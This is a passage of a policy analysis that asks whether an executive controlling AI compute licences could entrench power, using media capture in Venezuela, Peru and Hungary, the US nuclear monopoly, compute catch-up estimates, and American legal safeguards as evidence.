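### Did closing RCTV help Chávez?

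Six months after RCTV's closure, Chávez lost a referendum on constitutional changes that included abolishing presidential term limits. The changes got 49 percent of the vote, a year after he won re-election with 63 percent. Seventy percent of Venezuelans opposed the closure, but the referendum asked about other things, so the result alone can't show how RCTV's absence affected his support.

Knight and Tribin (2019), in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, measured how losing opposition television affected support for Chávez. After RCTV closed, one opposition channel, Globovisión, remained on the air, but an ordinary aerial could pick it up only around Caracas and Valencia. People elsewhere lost opposition television unless they had cable. Knight and Tribin used the location, height and power of Globovisión's four transmitters to estimate that its signal covered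 most of the area in 16 of 335 municipalities. They then compared how support for Chávez changed in those 16 and in the rest, using surveys from 2005 to 2011 and five national votes from 2004 to 2012.

Television ratings also show how viewers reacted. In the two cities with Globovisión, the average household without cable had watched 153 minutes of RCTV news a week. After the closure, it watched 78 more minutes of Globovisión's news, replacing about half of what it had lost. In the two comparison cities without the signal, households lost 102 minutes of opposition news and had no other channel to replace it. Hardly anyone watched the news on TVES.

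Chávez's approval ratings and vote share then fell in places with Globovisión relative to places without it. The gap appeared in 2007 and faded over the following years. Knight and Tribin suggest that viewers without opposition television gradually learned to discount what they watched.

Closing a channel can therefore backfire where people have an alternative. It is less clear whether the closure lost Chávez votes overall, because the study compares places with each other, and he could have lost support in Caracas while gaining some everywhere else. The two big cities also differed from other places before the closure. Knight and Tribin get similar results when they look only at the surrounding region, but Caracas also had some of the largest protests in 2007, and people who live near a protest may turn against a government whatever they see on television.

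A study by Kronick and Marshall gives more direct evidence of a backlash. It compares polling stations in areas with and without much cable television, according to Knight and Tribin, because cable subscribers got RCTV, an opposition channel, back within months. Chávez did relatively better where people could still watch RCTV, which makes sense if voters who had lost it were punishing him. He stayed in power despite both backlashes, winning the vote to abolish term limits at the second attempt, in February 2009, and another presidential election in 2012.

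### What Montesinos paid in Peru

Peru's government bribed television channels instead of closing them. Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief who ran much of the country for President Alberto Fujimori, paid bribes, made people sign for the money, and secretly filmed them taking it so that he could blackmail them later. In *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), McMillan and Zoido used the receipts and videotapes from 1998 to 2000 to work out how much it cost to buy off each check on the government's power.

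| Who took bribes | How many Montesinos needed | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Ten more votes for a majority in Congress | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | A majority in important cases | $5,000–10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000 |
| Television channels | All the widely watched ones | $500,000–1.5 million for the biggest three | Over $3 million |

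Television owners cost more to bribe than politicians, partly because they were richer. McMillan and Zoido argue that they also had much better bargaining positions. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed only ten of the 69 opposition members for a majority and could choose the cheapest. (He bought seventeen, including five who stayed in their own parties as informants.) If one asked for too much, he could go to the next. He couldn't do this with television owners, because a single honest channel could expose the whole scheme to everyone.

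They express this with a function V(M, J), the value to Montesinos of controlling the media (M = 1 if he does, 0 if not) and the judges (J = 1 or 0). In their account, V(0, 1) = 0, because controlling the judges is worthless if television can still inform the public. V(1, 0) is positive, and V(1, 1) is higher still, because controlling the judges helps him control the media.

Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, has said he turned down a $19 million bribe. In 1997 his channel reported on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's income. The law barred foreigners from owning television channels, so the government stripped the Israeli-born Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship, and a friendly judge gave control of the channel to other shareholders. Silencing him led to protests in Lima and a resolution in the US House of Representatives, which helps explain why Montesinos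 preferred bribery.

Montesinos's scheme collapsed because of Channel N, a small cable outlet with tens of thousands of viewers that he hadn't bothered to buy. Its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, valued its reputation too much to sell it cheaply, if at all. In September 2000 Channel N repeatedly broadcast a leaked video of Montesinos bribing a congressman. The bigger channels soon showed it too, and within weeks the government was falling apart. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

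The bribes therefore reflect what Montesinos thought he needed, and he was wrong about Channel N. The figures for judges are also partly guesswork. But a tenfold difference in cost is large enough that the comparison would hold even if the figures were quite inaccurate, and Peru is fairly strong evidence that a ruler who wants to control information has to control nearly every outlet.

Montesinos also used favours that look much more like normal government. Officials spent heavily on advertising and let media companies work off their tax debts by running free public-health announcements. The economists Adam Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs studied this kind of bargain in Hungary in *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (2021). They looked for sudden shifts in state advertising and in newspapers' coverage of corruption scandals when an outlet changed owners or its owner fell out with the government.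 Readership doesn't usually change overnight, so it is unlikely to explain such shifts. They found that friendly outlets got much more state advertising and gave corruption scandals much less attention.

The Hungarian case involved no scarce input. An executive who couldn't license or allocate compute could still use government contracts to buy loyalty from AI companies, as Mexico's officials did with advertisements. Denying the executive control of compute would remove one tool of pressure but leave government contracts, the cheapest one.

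### The American monopoly on nuclear material

The US government once had a much stricter monopoly on nuclear material than almost anything now proposed for compute, and the country's elections stayed competitive. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all the fissionable material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. Congress didn't let private companies own reactors until 1954, or the material itself until 1964.

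Truman's party lost both houses of Congress three months after he signed the act and lost the presidency in 1952. The White House changed parties twice during the 18 years of full government ownership.

Officials did abuse their position. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the government's nuclear monopoly, revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, ending his influence on nuclear policy. Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 2022 the energy secretary voided the decision because the process had been unfair. A government with a monopoly on AI could exclude its critics in the same way, although that would be a much less serious abuse than cancelling an election.

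One explanation is that Congress designed the monopoly carefully. Five civilian commissioners, confirmed by the Senate, ran it. The act also created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber belonging to the same party. The commission had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed", so a president couldn't hide the programme from the other party's leaders.

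Britain makes this explanation less convincing. Its government also took control of atomic energy in 1946, with far less oversight. Clement Attlee and a handful of ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Labour spent about £100 million on the project without telling Parliament. Winston Churchill was surprised to learn of the spending after he defeated Labour in the 1951 election. British elections had stayed competitive without anything like the American committee.

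The more likely explanation is that nuclear material, like the weapons made from it, is almost useless in domestic politics. No newspaper, campaign or court needed plutonium, so a government couldn't hurt them by withholding it. The nuclear case is good evidence that a democracy can survive a state monopoly on something extremely dangerous, but weak evidence about a monopoly on something that everyone uses. The joint committee may be worth copying anyway, because a president could do much more at home with a secret stock of chips than with one of plutonium.

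### Where the comparison with compute breaks

These cases are most useful for predicting how companies would behave under a discretionary licence. A company waiting to renew its cluster licence would be in much the same position as a Venezuelan station in 2007, and any help from the courts might come as late as it did for RCTV. Access to other suppliers would matter for compute too. *El Norte* was vulnerable because it couldn't import paper, and Caracas viewers were less vulnerable because they had Globovisión. An opposition party that could rent compute from five companies, or from abroad, would be hard to cut off.

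But newspapers use up their paper every day, whereas chips last for years. Caracas Chronicles' *What Newsprint-geddon hath wrougth* (2014) describes how *Tal Cual*, a Caracas newspaper critical of the government, was about to run out of newsprint when a state supplier gave it enough for one more month. A company that already has 100,000 chips can keep using them for years after officials stop it from buying more, though it will gradually fall behind. Remote enforcement would remove this protection. If chips needed a new certificate every month, their owner would depend on each renewal as *Tal Cual* depended on each delivery of newsprint.

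A more serious difference is that paper and airwaves carry speech, which is easy to copy, while compute can also supply labour, which isn't. Channel N could bring down a government because a video has to get out only once. If an executive controlled all the large clusters and the opposition had one small one, the opposition could still publish a scandal as well as Channel N did. But it couldn't check every line of a new budget, prepare a thousand lawsuits and answer every voter's letter while the government's clusters did ten times as much. Peru therefore gives reason to hope that the truth would get out, but much less reason to hope that the opposition could keep up with the government's work.

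The public might also be less likely to notice restrictions on compute. Millions of Venezuelans lost their soap operas along with RCTV's news, and many were furious. Knight and Tribin point out that people can adjust to such open censorship more easily than to hidden censorship. Banning a popular chatbot would probably cause a similar uproar, but few voters would notice if a campaign's data analysts or a newspaper's investigators quietly lost their computing time.

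Compute could also replace the people a ruler has to rely on. More than 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges over Montesinos's network, and any of them might have talked. His staff transcribed television news around the clock to check that the channels' owners were keeping their promises, a job AI can already do. With AI, he would still have had to control the channels, but he would have needed far fewer accomplices.

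Nixon also had officials who wouldn't cooperate. In the second part of the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting*, his aide John Dean complains that it is hard to get opponents' tax files out of the Internal Revenue Service because too many Democrats work there and the one man who used to fetch the files has been promoted to another agency. Nixon planned to replace the head of the service after the election, and then appointees at every level of the government. In 1972 his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, was already suggesting that they leave most of the jobs empty, which Nixon could have done with enough obedient AI.

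## Whether controlling compute means controlling advanced AI

Mexico's newsprint monopoly could put pressure on *El Norte* because a newspaper can't print without paper. An executive who controls compute has the same hold over rivals only if they can't get good AI some other way, which depends on what they need the compute for.

Training is the huge calculation that produces a model, and inference is running copies of the finished model. Training compute largely determines how capable a developer's best model is, while inference compute determines how much work the model can do. A rival short of training compute can wait for better methods or download a model somebody else has trained, but neither helps much if the rival has hardly any chips to run the model on.

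### Waiting for better methods

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability keeps falling as algorithms and training data improve. Suppose it halves every m months, and a leader has just trained a model on 80,000 chips. Training an equivalent model would take 40,000 chips after m months, 20,000 after 2m months, and 10,000 after 3m months. A rival with 10,000 chips, one eighth of the leader's compute, could therefore train an equivalent model after 3m months. More generally, the wait is m × log₂(r) months, where r is the leader's compute divided by the rival's.

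Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute alone improves a model, and attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods. Its central estimate is that compute needs fall sixfold a year, but the estimate is fourfold using one Llama family and twentyfold using another.

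MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. This is closer to a rival's situation, since a rival only has to match a model that already exists. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review of the evidence, gives a rough guess of tenfold progress a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

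| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | m | Wait with one eighth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 23 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 14 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 11 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months | 6 months |

Eleven months is a reasonable working figure. On the same estimate, the largest independent firm in the 100-unit example could offset a 4 to 1 disadvantage in chips if its methods were about seven months ahead, rather than sixteen.

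The leader keeps advancing, though. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If methods also improve tenfold a year, the leader advances as if its compute were growing fiftyfold a year. At that pace, having an eighth as many chips puts the rival a little over six months behind. If the rival's cluster grows as fast as the leader's, the gap stays at about six months indefinitely.

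If officials let the rival keep its chips but refused it a licence to add more, after a year it would have one fortieth of the leader's compute and be 11 months behind. After two years it would be 16 months behind. An executive could therefore do a rival a lot of damage without revoking its licence. The effect would be smaller if the leader's own growth slowed, which seems likely at some point because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

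These figures roughly fit the gap between American and Chinese models. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At fiftyfold a year, a company with a tenth of the compute would be about seven months behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The close match is partly luck, since spending isn't the same as training compute and these companies are only part of each country's industry.

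### Why catching up may be harder than the arithmetic suggests

Some improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes of this kind. In its experiments, replacing an older model design with a modern one cut the compute needed about sixfold in a tiny run and 26-fold in a run thirty times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that saves half the compute in a small run but 99.9 percent of it at frontier scale.

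A company with an eighth of the leader's chips would probably lose little from this, but a university with a thousandth of them might have to wait much longer than the formula predicts. The evidence is thin, because the paper extrapolated from very small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger.

Rivals also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities and took 3 percent of the compute to train. But a rival can only distil a model it can use. American companies currently sell access to most of their best models, and Chinese developers allegedly train on the answers. If an executive kept the best model to itself, rivals could not distil it. Today's measured gaps therefore probably understate how far behind rivals would fall under such a monopoly.

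### Downloading a model

An opposition party doesn't need to train its own model if it can download a good one. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), nobody can recall the copies.

On Epoch AI's general capability index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is bigger for hacking skills, at six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, compared with four to six months on public tests, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

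The gap between frontier and open models also widens and narrows in a cycle that averages hide. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes frontier developers jumping ahead and open models then closing most of the distance. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key tests.

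A model that is half a year old can still do a lot. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI had found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

So an executive who licensed every large cluster in the country would still have trouble keeping a good model away from the opposition. But the opposition's access would depend on where the models come from. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, reports that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights. The Chinese government could end that. The opposition would keep its old models, but they would fall further behind each month. The government could also easily attack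 a party for relying on Chinese models.

The executive could try to ban foreign models instead. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that some American officials want to put Chinese developers on trade blacklists or warn companies against their models. A ban would stop most companies from using a model openly, even if it couldn't remove the file from anyone's computer. The article also reports that Washington's unpredictable control of access to models such as Fable is pushing customers towards Chinese ones. Viewers in Caracas made a similar switch to Globovisión when RCTV closed.

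### Small sites and foreign clouds

Chips working on one training run have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually keep them in one place. They can spread a run over several sites by combining the sites' results less often, though this is less efficient. As compute needs fall, the sites can also be smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024, even if compute needs fell only threefold each year. If those chips were split across ten sites of 100, each site would draw about 70 kilowatts before cooling, too little to stand out on a power grid.

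*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that small unmonitored clusters could eventually train catastrophically dangerous models. Such clusters would also weaken a government's control over AI, but they would be much more useful to criminals than to a lawful opposition. A political party that trained a model on a secret, unlicensed cluster would give the government a reason to prosecute its leaders. Newspapers and law firms would have the same problem, so they too need compute they can use openly.

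People could rent compute from a foreign cloud company openly and, in most countries, legally. An executive could respond by blocking payments or internet traffic, though either would be hard to hide. An American president could also use chip licences, because many foreign data centres run on American chips. A licence can depend on who a data centre's customers are, as under the November 2026 remote-access rule. But a president would need new rules and a plausible foreign threat to use licences against Americans who rent compute abroad.

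### The same model on more chips

Suppose the government and an opposition party run the same open-weight model, and each chip can handle ten copies. A government with 100,000 chips can run a million copies, while a party with 100 chips can run a thousand. If better software lets each chip handle thirty copies, both totals triple, and the government still has a thousand times as many. Better methods eventually let the party run a better model, but only more chips can give it a larger share of the country's AI labour.

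The party still gains in absolute terms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices of open-weight models, which competition keeps closer to costs, to estimate how quickly inference becomes more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the result as about 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. After three years at that rate, the party's 100 chips could do more than thirty times as much work of the same quality.

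How much a compute advantage helps the government depends on the task. A budget has a fixed number of pages, so once an opposition party has enough compute to check them all, the government gains nothing from being able to check them a thousand times. But the government can keep adding lawsuits, cyberattacks and surveillance, which gives the other side more work to do in response.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds a similar split in capability. It models developers with small budgets as following the same path as the frontier, but more slowly. In this model, both groups eventually succeed at almost every one-hour task, so the gap on those tasks closes. But the longest task each group can manage keeps growing, and it grows faster at the frontier. An opposition party could therefore have excellent AI help with everyday work and still be unable to match a government project that ran for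 months.

Extra copies of a model have diminishing value. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report which argues that even millions of AI researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results. But chips can also improve quality, because a model often gives better answers when it has more compute to work through a problem. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. That is a loose figure from a social media post, but companies clearly can do things with a model that its ordinary users can't afford.

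### When AI does the research

The gap in training could widen quickly if AI took over the work of improving AI. The best public evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and its tentative view that AI assistance accounts for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration.

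The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute and methods, so if only methods speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weighs these equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that,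 or four to nine times. Cotra's rough guess is higher, at tenfold, because the easiest discoveries come first.

In the same model, automating research would favour whoever has more chips. The pace of research is √(L × E), where L is research labour and E is compute for experiments. A rival with equally good human staff but one eighth of the compute works at √(1/8), or about 35 percent of the leader's pace. If AI does all the research, labour depends on chips too, and the rival's pace falls to √(1/8 × 1/8), or one eighth. The model is crude and ignores leaks of discoveries between companies, but the direction seems right, because a shortage of chips would then limit the rival's research labour as well as its experiments.

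A lead of a given length would also matter more. If everyone's progress doubled in speed, a rival seven months behind would be as far behind as fourteen months would have put it at the old pace. If only the leader's progress doubled in speed, the gap would grow each year by a year's progress at the old pace.

It is unclear how far AI progress could accelerate. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Epoch AI leans toward thinking that runaway progress is unlikely, because some of the biggest gains appear only in large training runs. If that is right, AI will improve less explosively, but an official who controls large clusters will have even more control over who improves it.

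For now, companies hold the research lead. Early access to new models doesn't give a president Anthropic's researchers or computing clusters. The government would need something like a single national project to gain its own research lead.

### Who would be on the losing side

A seven-month lead over a foreign state could matter a great deal in a war or a cyberattack, but it does little to keep a president in office, except as a reason for putting more compute under government control. China also has its own chips and developers, which the government cannot take away through domestic licensing.

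A large AI company has far more to lose from such a licence. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, which makes it the largest known AI data centre. A company with that much compute can train its own frontier models and sell them to the government's opponents. If officials stop it from expanding, it falls behind by several months each year and loses customers.

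Courts and opposition parties, by contrast, don't train frontier models and have almost no compute to lose. The government already has vastly more chips than they do. This hardly matters while they can buy the same AI as everyone else, but they become vulnerable if AI companies stop selling to them. An open-weight model would then let a judge's clerks summarise a thousand-page filing about as well as last year's best AI could, but a small court still couldn't keep up if the government used a million copies of an AI model to bring cases against everyone who had donated to the opposition.

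A self-coup can be over in days, so a six-month lead in AI capability would be long enough to plan and carry one out, provided the government had the loyal forces it needed. Slower entrenchment, such as Erdoğan's changes to the Turkish courts, can take years. In that time, opponents would eventually get any particular model, but the government would always have a newer one and many more copies. A permanent advantage in AI labour therefore seems more useful for slow entrenchment than a temporary lead in capability.

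### Few governments could monopolise chips

Most countries import nearly all their advanced chips. A prime minister in such a country depends on the American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments, which could refuse to supply a ruler who cancelled an election. If the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips from the latest twelve months make up about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold. A country that was cut off would therefore see its share of the world total fall by more than half within a year. It might buy from Huawei instead, but it would then depend on the Chinese government.

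But importing chips doesn't make control at home harder. A country without chip factories can ration compute at its ports, and a foreign embargo would stop both the government and the opposition from buying new chips. Foreign supply protects the opposition only if its members can still rent compute or download models from abroad. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends spreading the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

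The United States comes closest to being an exception, because so many leading chip designers and cloud companies are American. Taiwan or the Netherlands could still slow an American monopoly by restricting exports of chips or chipmaking machines, but Taiwan would find this very hard because it relies on American protection against China.

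## Legal and institutional safeguards and how they fail

If foreign suppliers would struggle to restrain an American president, restraint must come mostly from American law. But the executive runs the agencies that apply the law, and a president who wants to misuse compute controls will probably try to evade the safeguards too. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes while seizing power. It still expects them to help, partly because no single person can remove certain safeguards, and partly because leaders may never consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity.

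Each safeguard is easier to test against three hypothetical presidents. A law-abiding president follows rules and court rulings even when they are inconvenient, as Truman did when he gave back the steel mills. A loophole-seeking president obeys the letter of every ruling but exploits any gaps in the rules, and a defiant president ignores the courts.

### The five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for compute governance: exempting small-scale compute, reserving controls for harms that later penalties can't address, reviewing thresholds every year, adding legal safeguards, and protecting privacy through careful rules and new technology.

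Most of these measures reduce the power that a law creates in the first place. For example, future hardware might report only yes or no on whether a computation followed the rules, so the regulator would never learn what the computation was. This helps even against a defiant president, because officials can't misuse information that nobody collected. But the law is meant to cover companies with 100,000 chips, and only the legal safeguards limit how officials treat them.

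Sastry and colleagues suggest several procedural safeguards as examples, including notice-and-comment rulemaking, whistleblower protection, inspectors general and consumer advocates inside the regulator, judicial review, advisory boards and public reports. They don't examine whether these would work against a hostile executive.

### Testing the procedures

Notice-and-comment rulemaking requires an agency to answer important objections to a draft rule, so it would expose an attempt to replace a published audit with a national-interest test. But it doesn't apply to a decision about one company, so a president looking for a loophole would leave the rule unchanged and target a company's licence instead.

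Judicial review is more useful, and ordinary American law already gives licence-holders some protection. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must usually tell a company in writing what it did wrong and give it a chance to fix it before withdrawing its licence. A company that applies for renewal on time keeps its old licence until the agency decides, so officials would gain much less by delaying. However, Congress exempted export controls from these rules, and a cluster licence copied from export law might lack the same protections. An agency can also skip the warning if public safety requires it, and a president looking for a loophole would claim that it does.

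Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, have much weaker protection. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that the firings were unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone, because Trump could give the notice and fire them again.

Whistleblowers can expose misconduct before they are fired. If officials told an engineer at the licensing office to deliberately lose an application, the engineer could tell a newspaper that afternoon. Federal employees who suffer retaliation normally turn to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but Trump removed one of its members, and the Supreme Court kept her out of office while she sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Whistleblowing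 would also become rarer if obedient AI replaced the engineers.

Public reports usually come out too late to stop abuse, and a president looking for loopholes can classify the embarrassing parts. The reports are still useful to historians, prosecutors and voters in a later election.

### Leaving officials less to decide

Later proposals focus more on how much the law lets officials decide. A licensing statute could list a few fixed criteria, such as a completed safety audit and a security standard, and require the agency to license anyone who meets them. A judge could then check whether a company met the criteria. Since judges no longer defer to agencies on unclear statutes, the president couldn't easily reinterpret them. A president looking for a loophole would dispute the facts instead, perhaps by finding the audit incomplete. Courts are more reluctant to second-guess factual findings,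 which is a reason to let companies choose from several accredited auditors.

The law could also require officials to publish their reasons on the day they act and give any secret evidence to a judge. American courts normally judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, so officials who invent a reason can't normally defend the decision with a different one later. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected as contrived the Trump administration's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. The administration then ran out of time to print the forms with the question. This is good evidence that published reasons can defeat a pretext, although the case took more than a year.

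Londoño (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, notes that the government's power to sanction AI companies currently "faces few clear limits". Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, criticises the Fable 5 order for singling out one company.

Under automatic expiry, a power or order lapses on a set date unless renewed, as most of the Defense Production Act does. This restrains a president only if renewal requires a legislative vote or a judge's approval. Presidents can renew national emergencies themselves, and they kept the Iran emergency of November 1979 going for more than four decades.

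### Bringing in the legislature

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* also proposes requiring Congress to approve some of the government's own uses of AI in advance. Congress would list high-risk areas and ban certain AI systems from them by default. To lift the ban, the president would have to submit a detailed plan, including the system's guardrails and permitted uses, and win a vote in Congress.

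Requiring congressional approval suits emergency compute powers better than individual licences. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overrule officials through a vote of one chamber, so a statute couldn't let a committee approve or reject each revocation. If Congress passed a law revoking one company's licence, the company could challenge it as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, which the Constitution forbids. With less legal risk, Congress could let officials ration compute for 30 days in an emergency and require a new law for anything longer.

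When the president's party controls Congress, congressional consent may be a formality. A duty to report to opposition members as well is harder to neutralise. For example, a 1928 statute requires federal agencies to answer requests for information from any seven members of the House's main oversight committee, who can all belong to the minority. Presidents have resisted these requests, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether members can enforce them. In Germany, a quarter of the members of parliament can force parliament to open an inquiry.

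Forethought also wants a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. A compute law could similarly forbid officials from using licences against political opponents. The United States already has a similar rule for taxes. Since 1998, federal law has made it a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask for an audit of a particular taxpayer, and tax officials who receive such a request must report it.

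Federal prosecutors work for the president, who can also pardon aides and since 2024 has had broad immunity for official acts, so the threat of prison may be a weak deterrent. The duty to report an improper request is more promising because it gives the official who receives the request a reason to refuse and may create a witness to it.

### State right-to-compute laws

Adam Thierer and other critics of licensing might prefer to restrict governments directly. Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires the government to show that any restriction on lawful computing is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, so a company doesn't have to prove that the restriction is unreasonable. The act covers permits and administrative practices as well as laws, and its definition of computing resources ranges from hardware to algorithms.

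The act binds only state and local bodies and does not change federal law. The same law in Pennsylvania would not stop a federal agency from revoking a licence, though it might stop a governor from shutting down a data centre that served an opponent.

Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) lists similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. Most follow a model from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council, according to Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*. One of New Hampshire's two measures is a proposed constitutional amendment, which a later legislature couldn't repeal with an ordinary vote.

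Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that a December order by Trump listed state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure" among those the federal government shouldn't override. A president can withdraw that order at any time. If Congress put Montana's test into federal law, judges would probably accept national security as a compelling interest, but they might still ask why officials had to shut down a whole cluster over one security flaw.

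### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Law-abiding president | Loophole-seeking president | Defiant president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempting small-scale compute | Strong | Strong for individuals, none for large firms | Some, because officials have less data |
| Notice and comment | Catches bad rules | Weak against single decisions | None |
| Judicial review | Strong | Strong but often slow | Depends on who obeys the court |
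| Inspectors general | Useful | Weak | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Useful | Moderate | Leaks may still warn people |
| Public reports | Useful | Weak | Evidence for later |
| Fixed criteria | Strong | Fairly strong | Shows others that an order is unlawful |
| Published reasons | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Automatic expiry | Strong | Strong if officials can't reissue the order | Depends on who obeys |
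| Legislative consent | Strong | Strong only if opposition votes are needed | Depends on who obeys |
| Ban on use against opponents | Rarely needed | Weak, because motive is hard to prove | None |
| Reports to opposition members | Useful | Fairly strong | Early warning |
| State right-to-compute laws | None against federal action | None against federal action | None against federal action |
| Independent regulator | Useful | Weak in the US since June 2026 | Weak |

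The loophole-seeking president is the most important test, because most of the executives who weakened democracies in Bermeo's account worked through legal channels. The safeguards that hold up best against such a president, such as automatic expiration dates on orders, don't require anyone to prove a bad motive.

Law restrains a defiant president mainly through other people. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the legislature. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of legislators demand it. The legislators who got into the building voted to demand it about two and a half hours after the declaration, and Yoon gave way before dawn. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, credited the outcome partly to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.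 The rule was clear enough for them to know that Yoon had lost the right to command them to enforce martial law. It would have had less effect on robots trained to obey the president.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

The table's last row would have been different a year earlier. For about ninety years, Congress's usual way of making a regulator independent of the president was for-cause removal protection. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) five members serve seven-year terms, and its statute let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. A commissioner who refused to punish a company that the president disliked could therefore expect to keep the job.

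In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He gave none of the reasons for removal listed in the statute, and told them instead that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

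Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, so the president must be able to fire anyone who exercises it. An agency exercises that power whenever it carries out a federal law "against private parties". Roberts noted that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies. An agency that set compute thresholds, decided on licences and sued unlicensed operators would do all three, so a president could fire its head for refusing to revoke a licence.

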